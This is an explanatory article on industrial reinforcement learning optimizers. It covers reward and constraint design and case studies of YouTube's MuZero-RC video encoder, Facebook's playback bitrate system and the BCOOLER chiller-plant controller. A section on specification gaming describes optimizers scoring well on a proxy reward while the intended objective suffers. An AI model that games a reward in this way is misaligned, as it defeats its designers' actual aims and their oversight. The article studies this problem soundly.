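# Reinforcement learning optimizers in industry: how they were specified, what went wrong and who oversaw them

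## What is a reinforcement learning optimizer, and where do companies use one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience which actions earn the highest score. A reinforcement learning optimizer uses this method to repeatedly choose a setting in a working system, such as how coarsely to compress the next frame of a video or how cold to make the water that cools a building, and it improves its choices from the results. People define the score and the limits, and the program searches for the settings that score highest within those limits. Companies have used such optimizers in video encoding, cooling, chip design, advertising, ride-hailing, stock control, pricing and recommendation.

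A home heating controller illustrates the parts of a reinforcement learning optimizer. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump, floor heating and a family of five. Every 15 minutes the controller takes an *action*, which is to set how hard the heat pump runs, from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). The *state* is the situation at that moment, including the room temperature, the heat stored in the floor and walls, the hour and the weather. The controller has readings for only some of these. After each action it receives a *reward*, here a negative number that drops further with more electricity use and with each degree the room is too cold or too warm. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns the readings into a setting. An *episode* is one complete run of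 the task, which lasted seven days in training.

Floor heating is slow and the family comes home around 20:00 on weekdays, so a good policy uses electricity earlier in the day, before anyone gets comfort from it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) recommends reinforcement learning only for problems of this kind, where actions change later states and rewards arrive late. If actions don't affect later states, a simpler method that learns the best action for each situation without looking ahead is enough.

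### The objective and its constraints

Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi), \qquad J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything left to chance, such as the weather, when actions follow the policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, except at $\gamma = 1$, where all rewards count equally.

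Companies seldom want one quantity at any price. The constrained form, which textbooks call a constrained Markov decision process, adds further quantities and a threshold for each:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le \beta_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

$J_{C_k}$ is the expected total of the $k$-th constraint quantity, and $\beta_k$ is its threshold. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) described a video encoder's task this way, as maximizing picture quality while keeping the bitrate (data per second of video) below a target. The constraint applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the limit in some runs.

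The other way to express a limit is a penalty inside the reward. In the simulated house the reward was

$$r = -\text{energy} - w \times \text{discomfort}$$

and the weight $w$ acts as an exchange rate between electricity and degrees. At the lowest weights the best policy was to leave the heating off and accept the cold. Most of the change in energy use came as the weight rose from about 0.05 to 0.4. Designers often find such numbers by trying them out: Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

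Under a hard limit, no saving can justify a breach. In practice, though, a hard limit can work much like a weighted penalty, because a common way to solve the constrained form, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit back into a penalty and raises its weight for as long as breaches continue. In the simulated house, some breaches were unavoidable because an episode could start with the room already outside the comfort band, so the weight rose to the researchers' maximum of 100 in every run. The resulting controllers still broke the comfort limits at times, and they used about 30 percent more energy than those with an ordinary weight of 2, the largest in the main comparison. Changing the algorithm at that weight changed energy use by at most 2 percent. The way people wrote the comfort requirement therefore mattered much more than the choice of algorithm, at least in one simulated house with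 perfect weather forecasts.

Software can guarantee an action constraint, which limits the settings it chooses. For example, a program can check that the heat pump's setting lies between 0 and 1 before sending it. It cannot guarantee an outcome constraint, such as keeping the room above 20 °C, because the temperature also depends on the weather and the family. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two for real cooling plants at two sites. The policy could guarantee the limits on its own settings, but limits on later sensor readings required a prediction model. If the model is wrong, the plant can cross the limit.

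*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of constraint in the heating network of a research factory. An action constraint, enforced by the software, keeps the engines that make heat and electricity running for at least three hours once they start. An outcome constraint requires the temperature in the middle of a storage tank to stay between 45 and 85 °C during production. If the temperature leaves that range, the factory's older rule-based controller takes over until it returns.

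### Simulators, logs and live operation

A policy learns from experience, and each source of experience has a weakness. A simulator is safe and fast but never exactly matches the real system. The team behind the research factory's controller adjusted its simulator until the simulated totals over two days were within 6 percent of real measurements for electricity and 5 percent for gas. The policy ran stably in the real network but performed markedly worse than in simulation.

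Logged data come from the real system, usually from the controller that the new policy will replace. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes the usual cycle, in which the first policy learns from the old controller's logs, then runs and produces logs for the next policy to learn from. The old controller's logs contain nothing about situations it never reached. Rawat demonstrated the problem with a simulated shop whose customers come to expect discounts after seeing many of them. The best of six candidate policies was never to discount. One log recorded discounts set at random, so it included every possible action. A standard estimator using that log still ranked the six candidates no better than chance (a rank correlation of −0.04), because customers who have stopped expecting discounts are rare when discounts are random. With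 a log that mixed seven past policies, the same estimator's correlation rose to 0.70.

Learning in live operation avoids both problems, but the mistakes can harm real people or equipment. Rawat reports that a badly trained policy for bidding in Meta's advertising auctions can lose millions of dollars within hours. Meta instead added small random changes to its existing bids for two weeks, on a fraction of its traffic, and trained a policy on the records. Even this reduced performance by about half a percent.

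### Proxies and specification gaming

A reward has to be a number that a computer can calculate, so it is usually a proxy for what people want. In the heated house example, the reward uses the number of degrees the temperature is outside a set range as a proxy for the family's comfort. That number doesn't reflect draughts or whether anyone is home.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the written objective in a way its designers did not want. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching paper, gives an example in a gridworld, a small board of squares used to introduce students to reinforcement learning. The board has pits that the program should avoid. With the reward for falling into a pit set to +20, the learned policy headed for the nearest pit in all ten training runs. The training had worked correctly, because the pit was the best destination under that reward. At +5 the program also ended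 up in a pit, but a better policy existed and the training had failed to find it. More training could therefore help at +5 but not at +20, even though the behaviour looks the same in both cases.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) quotes a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. This condition is demanding, and a proxy that fails it may still work well for years under a weak optimizer. *CheatBench* (2026) cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in four domains, where stronger optimization could raise the proxy while performance on the intended objective fell. A company that replaces hand-written rules with a learned policy may therefore find faults in a measure that had caused no trouble before.

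### The systems in use

In most of the deployments Rawat documents, the learned part determines only one setting, price or score in a system the company already ran. The status given below for each deployment comes from the last published account of it.

| Operator and system | Decision | Reward | Main constraint | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, video encoder (MuZero-RC) | How coarsely to compress each frame | Picture quality of the finished video | Bitrate below a target | Production, on part of live traffic |
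| Google and the building-controls firm Trane (BCOOLER) | Targets and on/off switches in a cooling plant | Lower energy use | Limits on settings and on predicted sensor readings | Trial at two sites |
| Google, chip layout (AlphaChip) | Where each component goes | Quality score of the finished layout | Ordinary hardware validation afterwards | Production, as a design tool |
| DiDi, ride-hailing | Long-run value of a driver's location, used in matching | Driver's fare income over the day | Existing matching software makes the assignment | Production |
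| Alibaba, stock control (DeepStock) | How much to reorder | Fewer stockouts, less time in storage | No hard limit; orders follow from a target stock level | Production |
| Alibaba, pricing on its Tmall marketplace | Price of each product | Revenue or profit per visitor | Same price for all customers at any one time | Trial |
| YouTube, recommender | Which videos to nominate | User engagement, judged by watch time | A separate model ranks the nominated videos | Production |
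| Facebook, notifications | Send or drop | Interactions and activity, less a charge for sending | Sending rate close to the earlier system's | Production |
| Meta, advertising auctions | Parameters of a bidding formula | Value of auctions won | Advertiser's budget | Production |
| OpenAI, language models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT) | Text of a response | Score from a model of human preferences | Penalty for drifting from the starting model | Production, in training before release |

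It is unclear whether the system that cools Google's own data centres is a reinforcement learning optimizer. Luo and colleagues present their algorithm as reinforcement learning and say it is similar to the one used in the data centres. Rawat does not count the data-centre system because no public primary source shows that its controller learns by reinforcement rather than only predicting.

### Why real systems are difficult

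Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who worked at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, compiled what became a standard list of nine difficulties:

1. The policy has to learn from fixed logs of another controller.
2. The real system yields few samples, and every experiment on it has a cost.
3. There are very many possible states and actions.
4. Some safety limits must never, or almost never, give way.
5. Sensors miss part of the state, and the system changes as it ages.
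6. The reward is unspecified, or combines several aims, or has to account for risk.
7. Operators want explanations of what the policy does.
8. The policy has to answer at the speed of the system.
9. Actions, readings or rewards arrive late.

They write that operators often take safety limits for granted and never state them, and that breaches are so rare in the logs that a policy can learn little about them from past data. They accept that a watchdog controller may be available to take over, but argue that designers should not rely on it. A year later, several of the same researchers returned to their list of difficulties in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). They defined each one formally, measured its effect on leading algorithms and released a set of test environments.

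Newer surveys mostly list the same problems but emphasize different ones. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, concentrate on systems that deal with people, where two problems dominate. The program gets few chances to interact, since users leave after too many poor suggestions, and the surroundings change so much that developers have to redesign and redeploy the system. They therefore treat deployment as a repeating cycle, with people analysing the data between rounds. Lademann and colleagues find the same need for repeated work in industrial plants, where a new machine or electricity tariff can require a revised simulator and fresh training. They add that security of supply and wear on machines have no direct price, so someone has to decide what each is worth against the energy bill. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators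 and Using Simulators* (2026) argues that most researchers work only in simulation, where pressure for good benchmark scores can displace the original aim of learning something useful for deployment.

### Why the evidence is uneven

Nearly everything public about the systems in the table comes from the companies that built them. In the cooling trial, which is typical, the authors worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, and Trane also supplied the controller used for comparison. Companies have good reason to publish systems that worked and little reason to describe ones they dropped, so readers can infer almost nothing about the success rate from the number of published successes.

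The data behind the results are also private. Alibaba's account of its stock-control system omits implementation details for confidentiality, and Rawat advises reading it as industrial evidence rather than audited accounting. The paper on YouTube's recommender reports no explicit guardrails for safety, quality or diversity, but outsiders cannot tell whether YouTube had any.

Papers do report failures, but seldom prominently. Mandhane and colleagues first tried the Lagrangian method on their video encoder and found that it was hard to tune and performed poorly in evaluation. Their detailed analysis is in an appendix. Much of the criticism of Google's chip placer came out in a public dispute.

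Academic research offers limited evidence about industrial use. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, in which only 11 percent of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had used it in a real building. Rawat found that many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data. Rawat counts a case as production only if there is documentation of what the learned part controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks it had and how the company measured its effect. Few cases meet that standard, and almost all come from a handful of very large technology firms with plentiful data and a strong existing system to build on. The one exception in Rawat's survey is a Chinese budget hotel chain, which reduced the policy's decision to a single average discount so that its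 managers would accept it.

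## How was YouTube's video encoder told what to optimize?

YouTube's encoder, the program that compresses uploaded videos, has to keep picture quality high and the bitrate below a target. In February 2022 DeepMind announced that a reinforcement learning policy called MuZero-RC (RC for "rate controller") was choosing one of the encoder's settings. MuZero is a DeepMind algorithm that had learned to play chess, Go and Atari games without being told the rules.

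### Rate control

A video is a sequence of still frames, and storing every frame in full would take too much data. A codec such as VP9, which YouTube uses widely, stores most frames as rounded differences from other frames. The quantization parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255, determines how coarse the rounding is. A low QP preserves more detail but uses more bits. Rate control means choosing a QP for each frame so that the whole video looks as good as possible at the target bitrate.

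The QP chosen for one frame affects other frames. If a video opens with a person talking and ends with sports highlights, bits spent on the talking are no longer available for the sports. Many frames also serve as references for later ones, so a poor reference frame lowers the quality of the frames that depend on it. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning* that a five-second clip has about 150 frames and therefore $256^{150}$ possible sequences of QPs. Encoding a single frame takes a few hundred milliseconds, so trying them all is impossible.

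The open-source VP9 software, libvpx, goes through each video twice. The first pass collects statistics on every frame, such as how much it moves and how hard it is to predict from its neighbours. The second pass encodes the frames in order and picks each frame's QP using rules that engineers wrote. MuZero-RC replaces only those rules. Its inputs are the first-pass statistics, the quality and size of the frames encoded so far, the type of the next frame, the video's length and the target bitrate, but not the pictures themselves.

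### PSNR, VMAF and BD-rate

The reward uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares the compressed video with the original pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between original and compressed pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. If every pixel is off by 8, the MSE is 64 and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is about 30 decibels (dB). Halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. PSNR is easy to calculate, but it counts an error in a patch of grass as much as an equal error in a face.

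VMAF, which Netflix published in 2016, combines several measurements to predict the score viewers would give the picture. A third measure, SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

Engineers compare two controllers by encoding the same video at several bitrates with each one and drawing a curve of quality against bitrate for each. The BD-rate is the average difference in bitrate between the two curves at equal quality. A PSNR BD-rate of −5 percent means the new controller needs 5 percent less data on average to reach the same PSNR. Engineers can also calculate BD-rate with VMAF or SSIM, which can give quite different results.

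### Why one penalty weight could not suit every video

Mandhane and colleagues used a constrained objective in which the reward is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the finished video, given after the last frame. They worked with 480p video and bitrate targets from 256 to 768 kilobits per second (kbps).

The Lagrangian method combines the PSNR and the bitrate limit in a single score:

$$\text{PSNR} - \lambda \,(\text{bitrate} - \text{target})$$

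The weight $\lambda$ sets how many decibels of quality count as much as one kbps of bitrate. Across the training videos, one extra kbps added roughly 0.005 dB on average, but the gain varied a lot between videos. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.005. In a sports clip where an extra kbps at the target still adds 0.01 dB, going over the target raises the score. In a clip of a person talking, where it adds only 0.001 dB, the policy scores higher by staying well below the target. The right $\lambda$ therefore depends on both the clip and the target.

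The results of the Lagrangian version fit this explanation. About 26 percent of its encodings exceeded the target, nearly all of them by more than 5 percent, and fewer than 1 percent came within 5 percent of it. Measured by PSNR BD-rate, it needed 256 percent more data than libvpx's own controller. More tuning might have improved these results.

A fixed weight had worked on a narrower problem. In the earlier project, which involved many of the same people, Mao and colleagues searched for the best QPs for one video at a time, with a penalty of 0.02 dB for each kbps over the target and no credit for staying under it. That penalty is four times the average quality gain from an extra kbps, so for most videos overshooting loses more than it gains, and the bitrates in their search stayed close to the target.

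Such a search has to encode each video many times, so the team trained a neural network to imitate its results on new videos. Simple imitation met the bitrate target on only about 20 percent of test videos. Several refinements raised this to more than half. The team then added a hand-designed correction that shifted the QP whenever the total bits used so far went outside upper and lower bounds set for that point in the video. With the correction, 86 percent of videos came in under 520 kbps for a target of 512, compared with 99 percent for libvpx's controller.

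### Competing against its own past results

MuZero-RC dispenses with the exchange rate. For each pair of video and target bitrate, the training software keeps a running average of the PSNR and of the overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target. It compares each new encoding with those averages and records a win (+1) or a loss (−1). Mandhane and colleagues call this self-competition. The formula is

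$$\text{return} = \operatorname{sgn}(P - \bar{P}) \cdot \mathbb{1}[O \le 0 \text{ and } \bar{O} \le 0] \; - \; \operatorname{sgn}\big(\max(O,0) - \max(\bar{O},0)\big)$$

where $P$ and $O$ are the PSNR and overshoot of the new encoding, and $\bar{P}$ and $\bar{O}$ are the running averages. The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, so quality matters only when both the new encoding and the average are within the target.

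These invented examples use a target of 512 kbps:

| Running average | New encoding | Quality term | Overshoot term | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 508 kbps, 38.0 dB | 510 kbps, 38.3 dB | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 508 kbps, 38.0 dB | 530 kbps, 39.0 dB | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 540 kbps, 38.5 dB | 520 kbps, 38.2 dB | 0 | +1 | +1 |

In the second row, the encoding loses because it goes over the target, even though its quality is a full decibel higher. In the third row, the encoding is still over the target and looks slightly worse than before, but it wins because the overshoot shrank from 28 to 8 kbps. The same 520 kbps encoding would lose if the average were already within the target.

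The return depends only on whether an encoding is better or worse than the running average of earlier ones. If earlier encodings stayed within the bitrate target, exceeding it by 1 kbps is penalized as much as exceeding it by 100. The same return can be used for every video because it doesn't require converting decibels of quality into kilobits. The newest encoding makes up 90 percent of the running average, so the policy is in effect compared with its last attempt or two. Each encoding is a separate episode, so training doesn't reward the policy for doing badly now to make the next win easier.

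The method needs a lot of computing because the software must encode each video at each target several times before the average is a useful baseline. Training used 20,000 short videos with five possible targets each and produced 400 million encoded frames on about 3,000 processor cores.

Mandhane and colleagues also trained an "augmented" version, which replaces PSNR in the formula with

$$\text{PSNR} - 0.005 \times \text{overshoot}$$

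An encoding 100 kbps under the target has an overshoot of −100 and gains half a decibel in the comparison. Bitrate is therefore again traded against quality, at 0.005 decibels per kbps, which was set to match the average value of a kilobit. This trade applies only within the target, so higher quality can't make up for exceeding it. Small changes to the rate made no significant difference.

### Results on 3,062 clips

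The developers tested both versions on 3,062 five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube videos, at nine target bitrates. During training, MuZero-RC looked ahead by simulating possible choices. In the tests it skipped the simulation and used the QP to which its network gave the highest probability, because a working encoder has little time for each decision.

| | libvpx controller | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
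|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed for equal PSNR | baseline | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| Data needed for equal SSIM | baseline | −3.68% | −5.11% |
| Data needed for equal VMAF | baseline | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Encodings over target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Encodings more than 5% over target | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Encodings within 5% of target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

The old controller's 64 percent looks worse than it was because most of its overshoots were small, and the developers consider small overshoots acceptable in practice. The training return was stricter than the engineers' requirement, and the policy still exceeded the bitrate limit in a fifth of cases. The limit is an outcome constraint because a frame's size is known only after encoding.

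Anyone can check the libvpx column by running libvpx on the same public clips. Checking the other columns would require training a new controller from the published description, which would be expensive.

### What the gap between PSNR and VMAF means

MuZero-RC's bitrate saving at equal quality falls from 4.72 percent to 0.53 percent when VMAF replaces PSNR as the quality measure. With the same change, the augmented version keeps about 30 percent of its saving. VMAF is an independent check because it was not in the reward.

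If YouTube used the gains to cut the bitrate until PSNR matched the old controller's, average VMAF would end up slightly lower than the old controller's. At the same bitrate, though, the policy improved both measures on average, but VMAF much less than PSNR. This is a mild form of the proxy problem, in which optimization still helps, but less than the proxy indicates.

VMAF is also a proxy, and engineers can evidently tune an encoder to do much better on it while PSNR hardly moves, the reverse of what happened with MuZero-RC. The release notes for AOMedia's *SVT-AV1 v4.2.0* (2026), an encoder for the newer AV1 codec, list a mode that aims for about a 15 percent better VMAF BD-rate with minimal loss of PSNR. Mandhane and colleagues, who report no tests with human viewers, note that their method could use VMAF as its quality measure. A controller trained that way would need to be checked with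 a different measure.

One failure was visible to people. Chenjie Gu, one of the DeepMind researchers, described it to Jeremy Kahn, who reported it in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022). MuZero-RC handled complex videos very well but struggled with slideshows. It often gave more data to the transitions, where the picture changes quickly, and too little to the slides that people want to look at. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hard-coded rules for that kind of video.

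The trouble with slideshows could come from a wrong reward or from incomplete training, as in the gridworld example. Gu's explanation, that the system doesn't understand how people experience video, points to the reward, since PSNR doesn't account for which frames a viewer cares about. But a slide usually stays on screen far longer than a transition, so errors in the slide should weigh heavily in a PSNR calculated over the whole video. The policy may instead have learned to give bits to moving frames, which worked in training clips of 3 to 7 seconds but carried over badly to slideshows. More slideshows in the training data would help only if the training was incomplete. The hard-coded rules work in either case, but only for a type of video whose problem someone has noticed.

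Some surprising choices were not mistakes. Encoders traditionally give many bits to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. Gu told Kahn that for many videos MuZero-RC needed to give many bits to only one of the two. The search in the 2020 project also often gave such frames fewer bits than libvpx does, and used the saved bits to improve other frames.

### Live use and oversight

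DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average bitrate reduction of 4 percent on live YouTube traffic. This is close to the 4.72 percent from the offline test, but the announcement doesn't state which version YouTube used, how many videos were included, the margin of error or how the comparison was made. Kahn adds that there was "no noticeable loss in video quality", without naming a measure. Given the offline results, it matters whether YouTube held PSNR, VMAF or viewers' ratings constant. DeepMind also had a financial interest in the result, since Google paid it royalties for its technology.

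Accounts of how widely YouTube used the system differ. In its announcement, DeepMind mentioned "a portion" of live traffic. On the same day, Kahn quoted the DeepMind researcher Anton Zhernov as saying that it was active on most YouTube videos, but not all. Timing may explain some of the difference, if DeepMind was describing the launch and Zhernov was describing later use.

The published accounts describe some human control. People set the target bitrate, the policy controlled a single setting, and the developers tested it offline before using it on part of the traffic. Engineers also examined its behaviour closely enough to find the slideshow problem, though Kahn doesn't report whether this was before or after launch. DeepMind's announcement doesn't mention guardrail metrics, such as viewer complaints or interrupted playback, or who could switch the policy off and under what conditions.

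By June 2023, MuZero was also helping to decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames serve as references for others, according to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023). The company reported "more bitrate savings" from this but gave no figure. Its *YouTube* (2023) page, from the same month, repeats the 4 percent and describes it as the result at launch.

It is unclear whether YouTube was still using MuZero-RC in 2025 and 2026. Google DeepMind's undated page *AlphaZero and MuZero* describes MuZero in the present tense as helping to compress YouTube videos. MuZero-RC was built for VP9, but part of the industry's video has moved to AV1, and Meta (2026) lists YouTube among the companies that stream AV1 at scale. MuZero-RC's developers expected the method to work with other codecs.

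In May 2026, the AV1 software libaom added an experimental option to connect an outside rate controller (Chang, 2026, *libaom v3.14.0 Pinkie Pie Released*). AOMedia's *aom_ext_ratectrl.h* (2025) lets an outside model choose both the QP and the grouping of frames, the two kinds of decision that Google DeepMind had described for MuZero. Debian's *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h* offers the same choices for VP9. In the AV1 version, the encoder falls back to its ordinary controller for a frame only when the model returns a reserved value of −1 instead of a QP. Neither the release notes nor the code mentions MuZero or YouTube, so they show only that a company could use a learned controller with AV1.

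### Facebook's approach to weighing quality against stalling

Hongzi Mao, who led the 2020 imitation project as an intern at DeepMind, had earlier worked on a related problem at Facebook. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes ABRL, a system that chooses bitrates during playback, after the encoder has finished. Facebook stores each video in short chunks at several bitrates, and the viewer's player picks a version of the next chunk. A high bitrate gives a sharper picture, but playback stalls if the chunk arrives late.

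After each chunk the reward was

$$r = w_b\, b^{v_b} - w_d\, d^{v_d} + w_c\, \mathbb{1}[d > 0]$$

Here $b$ is the chosen bitrate and $d$ is the time spent stalled. The last term applies whenever there is any stall, and is a penalty if $w_c$ is negative. A higher bitrate counts as a benefit here because it is a proxy for picture quality. YouTube's encoder was supposed to deliver the same quality with less data, so in that case the benefit was the 4 percent reduction in bitrate.

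Facebook wanted to beat its existing algorithm on both quality and stalling, but that aim doesn't determine the three weights and two exponents, so the team searched for them with Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. In each trial, the team trained a complete policy with one set of numbers and measured its quality and stalling in a simulator. The simulator replayed network conditions recorded in real viewing sessions, and training used more than 100,000 of these recordings.

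The search began with 64 random starting points, then sought higher quality while allowing stalling to be at most 5 percent worse than under the existing algorithm. Within three rounds, it found several sets of weights that improved both quality and stalling. Many more sets improved quality than reduced stalling, and for the live experiment the team chose from the policies that reduced stalling most. The team therefore made the final trade-off by comparing the measured results of finished policies, which is easier than guessing in advance what a second of stalling is worth.

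The live experiment lasted a week and covered more than 30 million viewing sessions worldwide. Average bitrate rose by 1.6 percent, stalls fell by 0.4 percent and people watched for 0.2 percent longer. On connections slower than 500 kbps, bitrate rose by 5.9 percent and stalls fell by 2.4 percent. Like YouTube, Facebook measured its own results, but it reported stalls and watch time as well as bitrate.

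The policy in that experiment was not the neural network that came out of training. Mao and colleagues noticed that the network's choices followed nearly straight lines, so they replaced it with a formula that engineers could read and check:

$$\text{intended chunk size} = a \times \text{predicted bandwidth} + b \times \text{buffered video} + c$$

The player then picks the largest available version below that size. In simulation, the replacement raised the average stall rate by 0.8 percent and the 95th percentile by 8.9 percent, so making the policy readable mainly hurt the sessions that already stalled most. A linear formula trained directly with reinforcement learning failed to beat Facebook's existing algorithm. The team conceded that for a rule this simple, tuning its few numbers with Bayesian optimization was more practical than reinforcement learning. They expected reinforcement learning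 to be more useful once the policy could take in more information, such as the viewer's region or the content of the video. But such a policy would probably have to stay a neural network, which engineers could not check in the same way.

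## How do you write down everything a cooling plant must not do?

YouTube's rate controller chose one setting under one limit. BCOOLER, the controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane tested at a university and in a commercial building, chose twelve settings at a time under 83 limits. The managers of the two sites had never had to list those limits in a form that software could apply.

A chiller plant makes cold water for a large building's air conditioning. Fans blow warm indoor air across coils of cold water, which cools the air and warms the water. A chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, moves the heat from that water into a second loop of water. The second loop carries the heat to cooling towers outside, where evaporation releases it into the atmosphere. Running the towers harder uses more electricity, but it makes the second loop colder, so the chillers need less. The best balance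 depends on the weather, how much cooling the building needs and which machines are running.

Most plants follow hand-written rules that determine which machines run and each machine's setpoint, a target such as water at 44°F. The machine's own controls then adjust it toward that target. BCOOLER replaced Trane's rules, which served as its baseline controller, in choosing setpoints and switching machines on or off. It left the machines' own controls in place.

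### The reward and the limits

The reward was the negative of the electricity the plant used in each five-minute step. With that reward alone, the best policy would be to turn everything off, so the limits had to express every other requirement, including comfort, safety and wear on the machines.

At one of the sites, the twelve settings were the water temperature for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52°F), the target temperature for the towers, the water's flow and pressure, how many chillers, towers and pumps to run, and two settings for "free cooling", in which cold weather cools the water without the chillers' compressors. The policy based its choices on 50 sensor readings, which engineers had selected from 176.

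Fifty-nine of the limits were action constraints, such as keeping a chiller's setpoint at or below 42°F. The other 24 were outcome constraints, such as keeping the highest reading of one temperature sensor over the coming minutes at or below 45°F. Some were much harder to write. Luo and colleagues give this example of a limit on a temperature $t_1$:

$$t_1 \le \min\Big(h_3,\; 3 + \max\big(h_1,\; \min\big(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1 - l_1}{h_2 - l_2}(o_1 - l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

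The other symbols stand for sensor readings and values that the facility manager sets and may later change. The fraction describes a sloping line, so the permitted temperature rises or falls with conditions. The nested minimums and maximums limit how far it can move.

The developers could have turned the outcome constraints into penalties in the reward, but they found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalty for a breach should be. They instead required the forecast readings to meet every outcome constraint, and accepted that the actual readings would occasionally breach one.

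### How BCOOLER chose its settings

Every five minutes the software went through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the action constraints. Most were close to the current settings and a few were further away.
2. Ten neural networks predicted, for each combination, the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor would reach. All ten learned from the same records, but from different random starting points.
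3. The software calculated the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten predictions. It discarded a combination if $\mu + \sigma$ for any upper limit lay above that limit, with the corresponding test for lower limits.
4. In 95 percent of cases it picked the remaining combination with the lowest $\mu + \sigma$ for power.
5. In the other 5 percent it explored, which means it picked at random from the remaining combinations and favoured those with a low $\mu - \sigma$ for power.

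Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and only three candidates are left. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Warmest water, $\mu \pm \sigma$ | $\mu + \sigma$ | Power, $\mu \pm \sigma$ | $\mu + \sigma$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 ± 0.3°F | 44.3°F | 410 ± 5 kW | 415 kW | Chosen |
| B | 44.6 ± 0.6°F | 45.2°F | 385 ± 5 kW | 390 kW | Discarded |
| C | 44.5 ± 0.3°F | 44.8°F | 400 ± 20 kW | 420 kW | Allowed, not chosen |

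B is forecast to use the least power, and its average forecast is under the limit, but the networks' forecasts for it vary enough to rule it out. C is forecast to use 10 kW less than A on average, but the software normally prefers A because C's saving is less certain. When the software explores, uncertainty counts in C's favour (380 kW against 405 for A), so C becomes the more likely choice. B is still excluded. About 14 of the 288 decisions each day were exploratory.

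The margin $\sigma$ measures how much the ten networks disagree, so it can be small even when they are wrong. If the records they learned from are misleading, all ten can make the same mistake.

The 15-minute forecast also limited what BCOOLER could learn to control. A chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so switching one off required knowing that the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours, which was longer than the forecast covered. The developers used hand-written rules for that decision and the learned part for the remaining settings. They left the order in which chillers take turns out of the live experiments because the plant could change it only every few weeks.

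### Networks that ignored the settings

The early networks made good predictions but were useless for control. The old controller's records covered less than a year, and because it followed fixed rules, many of its settings hardly ever changed. The networks could predict power use well from the weather and the building's load alone, so they often ignored the settings.

A network like this makes the procedure useless. If it forecasts the same temperature for every combination of settings, the filter lets through either all 100,000 or none, and choosing the "cheapest" is meaningless. The usual test, which measures prediction error on past data, would not detect the problem because the settings barely vary in that data either.

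The developers tested the model by changing one setting at a time in its input and watching the forecast. They learned what to expect by asking cooling engineers and checking the answers against the records. For example, in one range of outdoor conditions, running two chillers used more energy than running one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. To test this, the developers would take a recorded moment with a low load and two chillers running, change the number of chillers to one, and compare the change in predicted energy use with the expected change. They collected a few dozen such relationships and generated many tests from each. The average error across all the tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

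To make the networks use the settings, the developers gave each group of predictions only the inputs that engineers considered relevant to it. They accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The networks still failed to learn how the number of pumps on the second loop affected energy use, although those pumps draw a lot of power. The team solved this by training only on data that BCOOLER had produced and discarding the old controller's records, which were about ten times as large.

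These tests check only relationships that engineers already know. They can show that a model has failed to learn one of those relationships, but they could still miss a wrong forecast for an unusual combination of settings.

### Limits that conflicted or were too tight

Facility managers could tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but listing every rule in advance was much harder. Before the live experiments, the developers, Trane and the managers wrote the longest list they could, and it still needed repeated correction.

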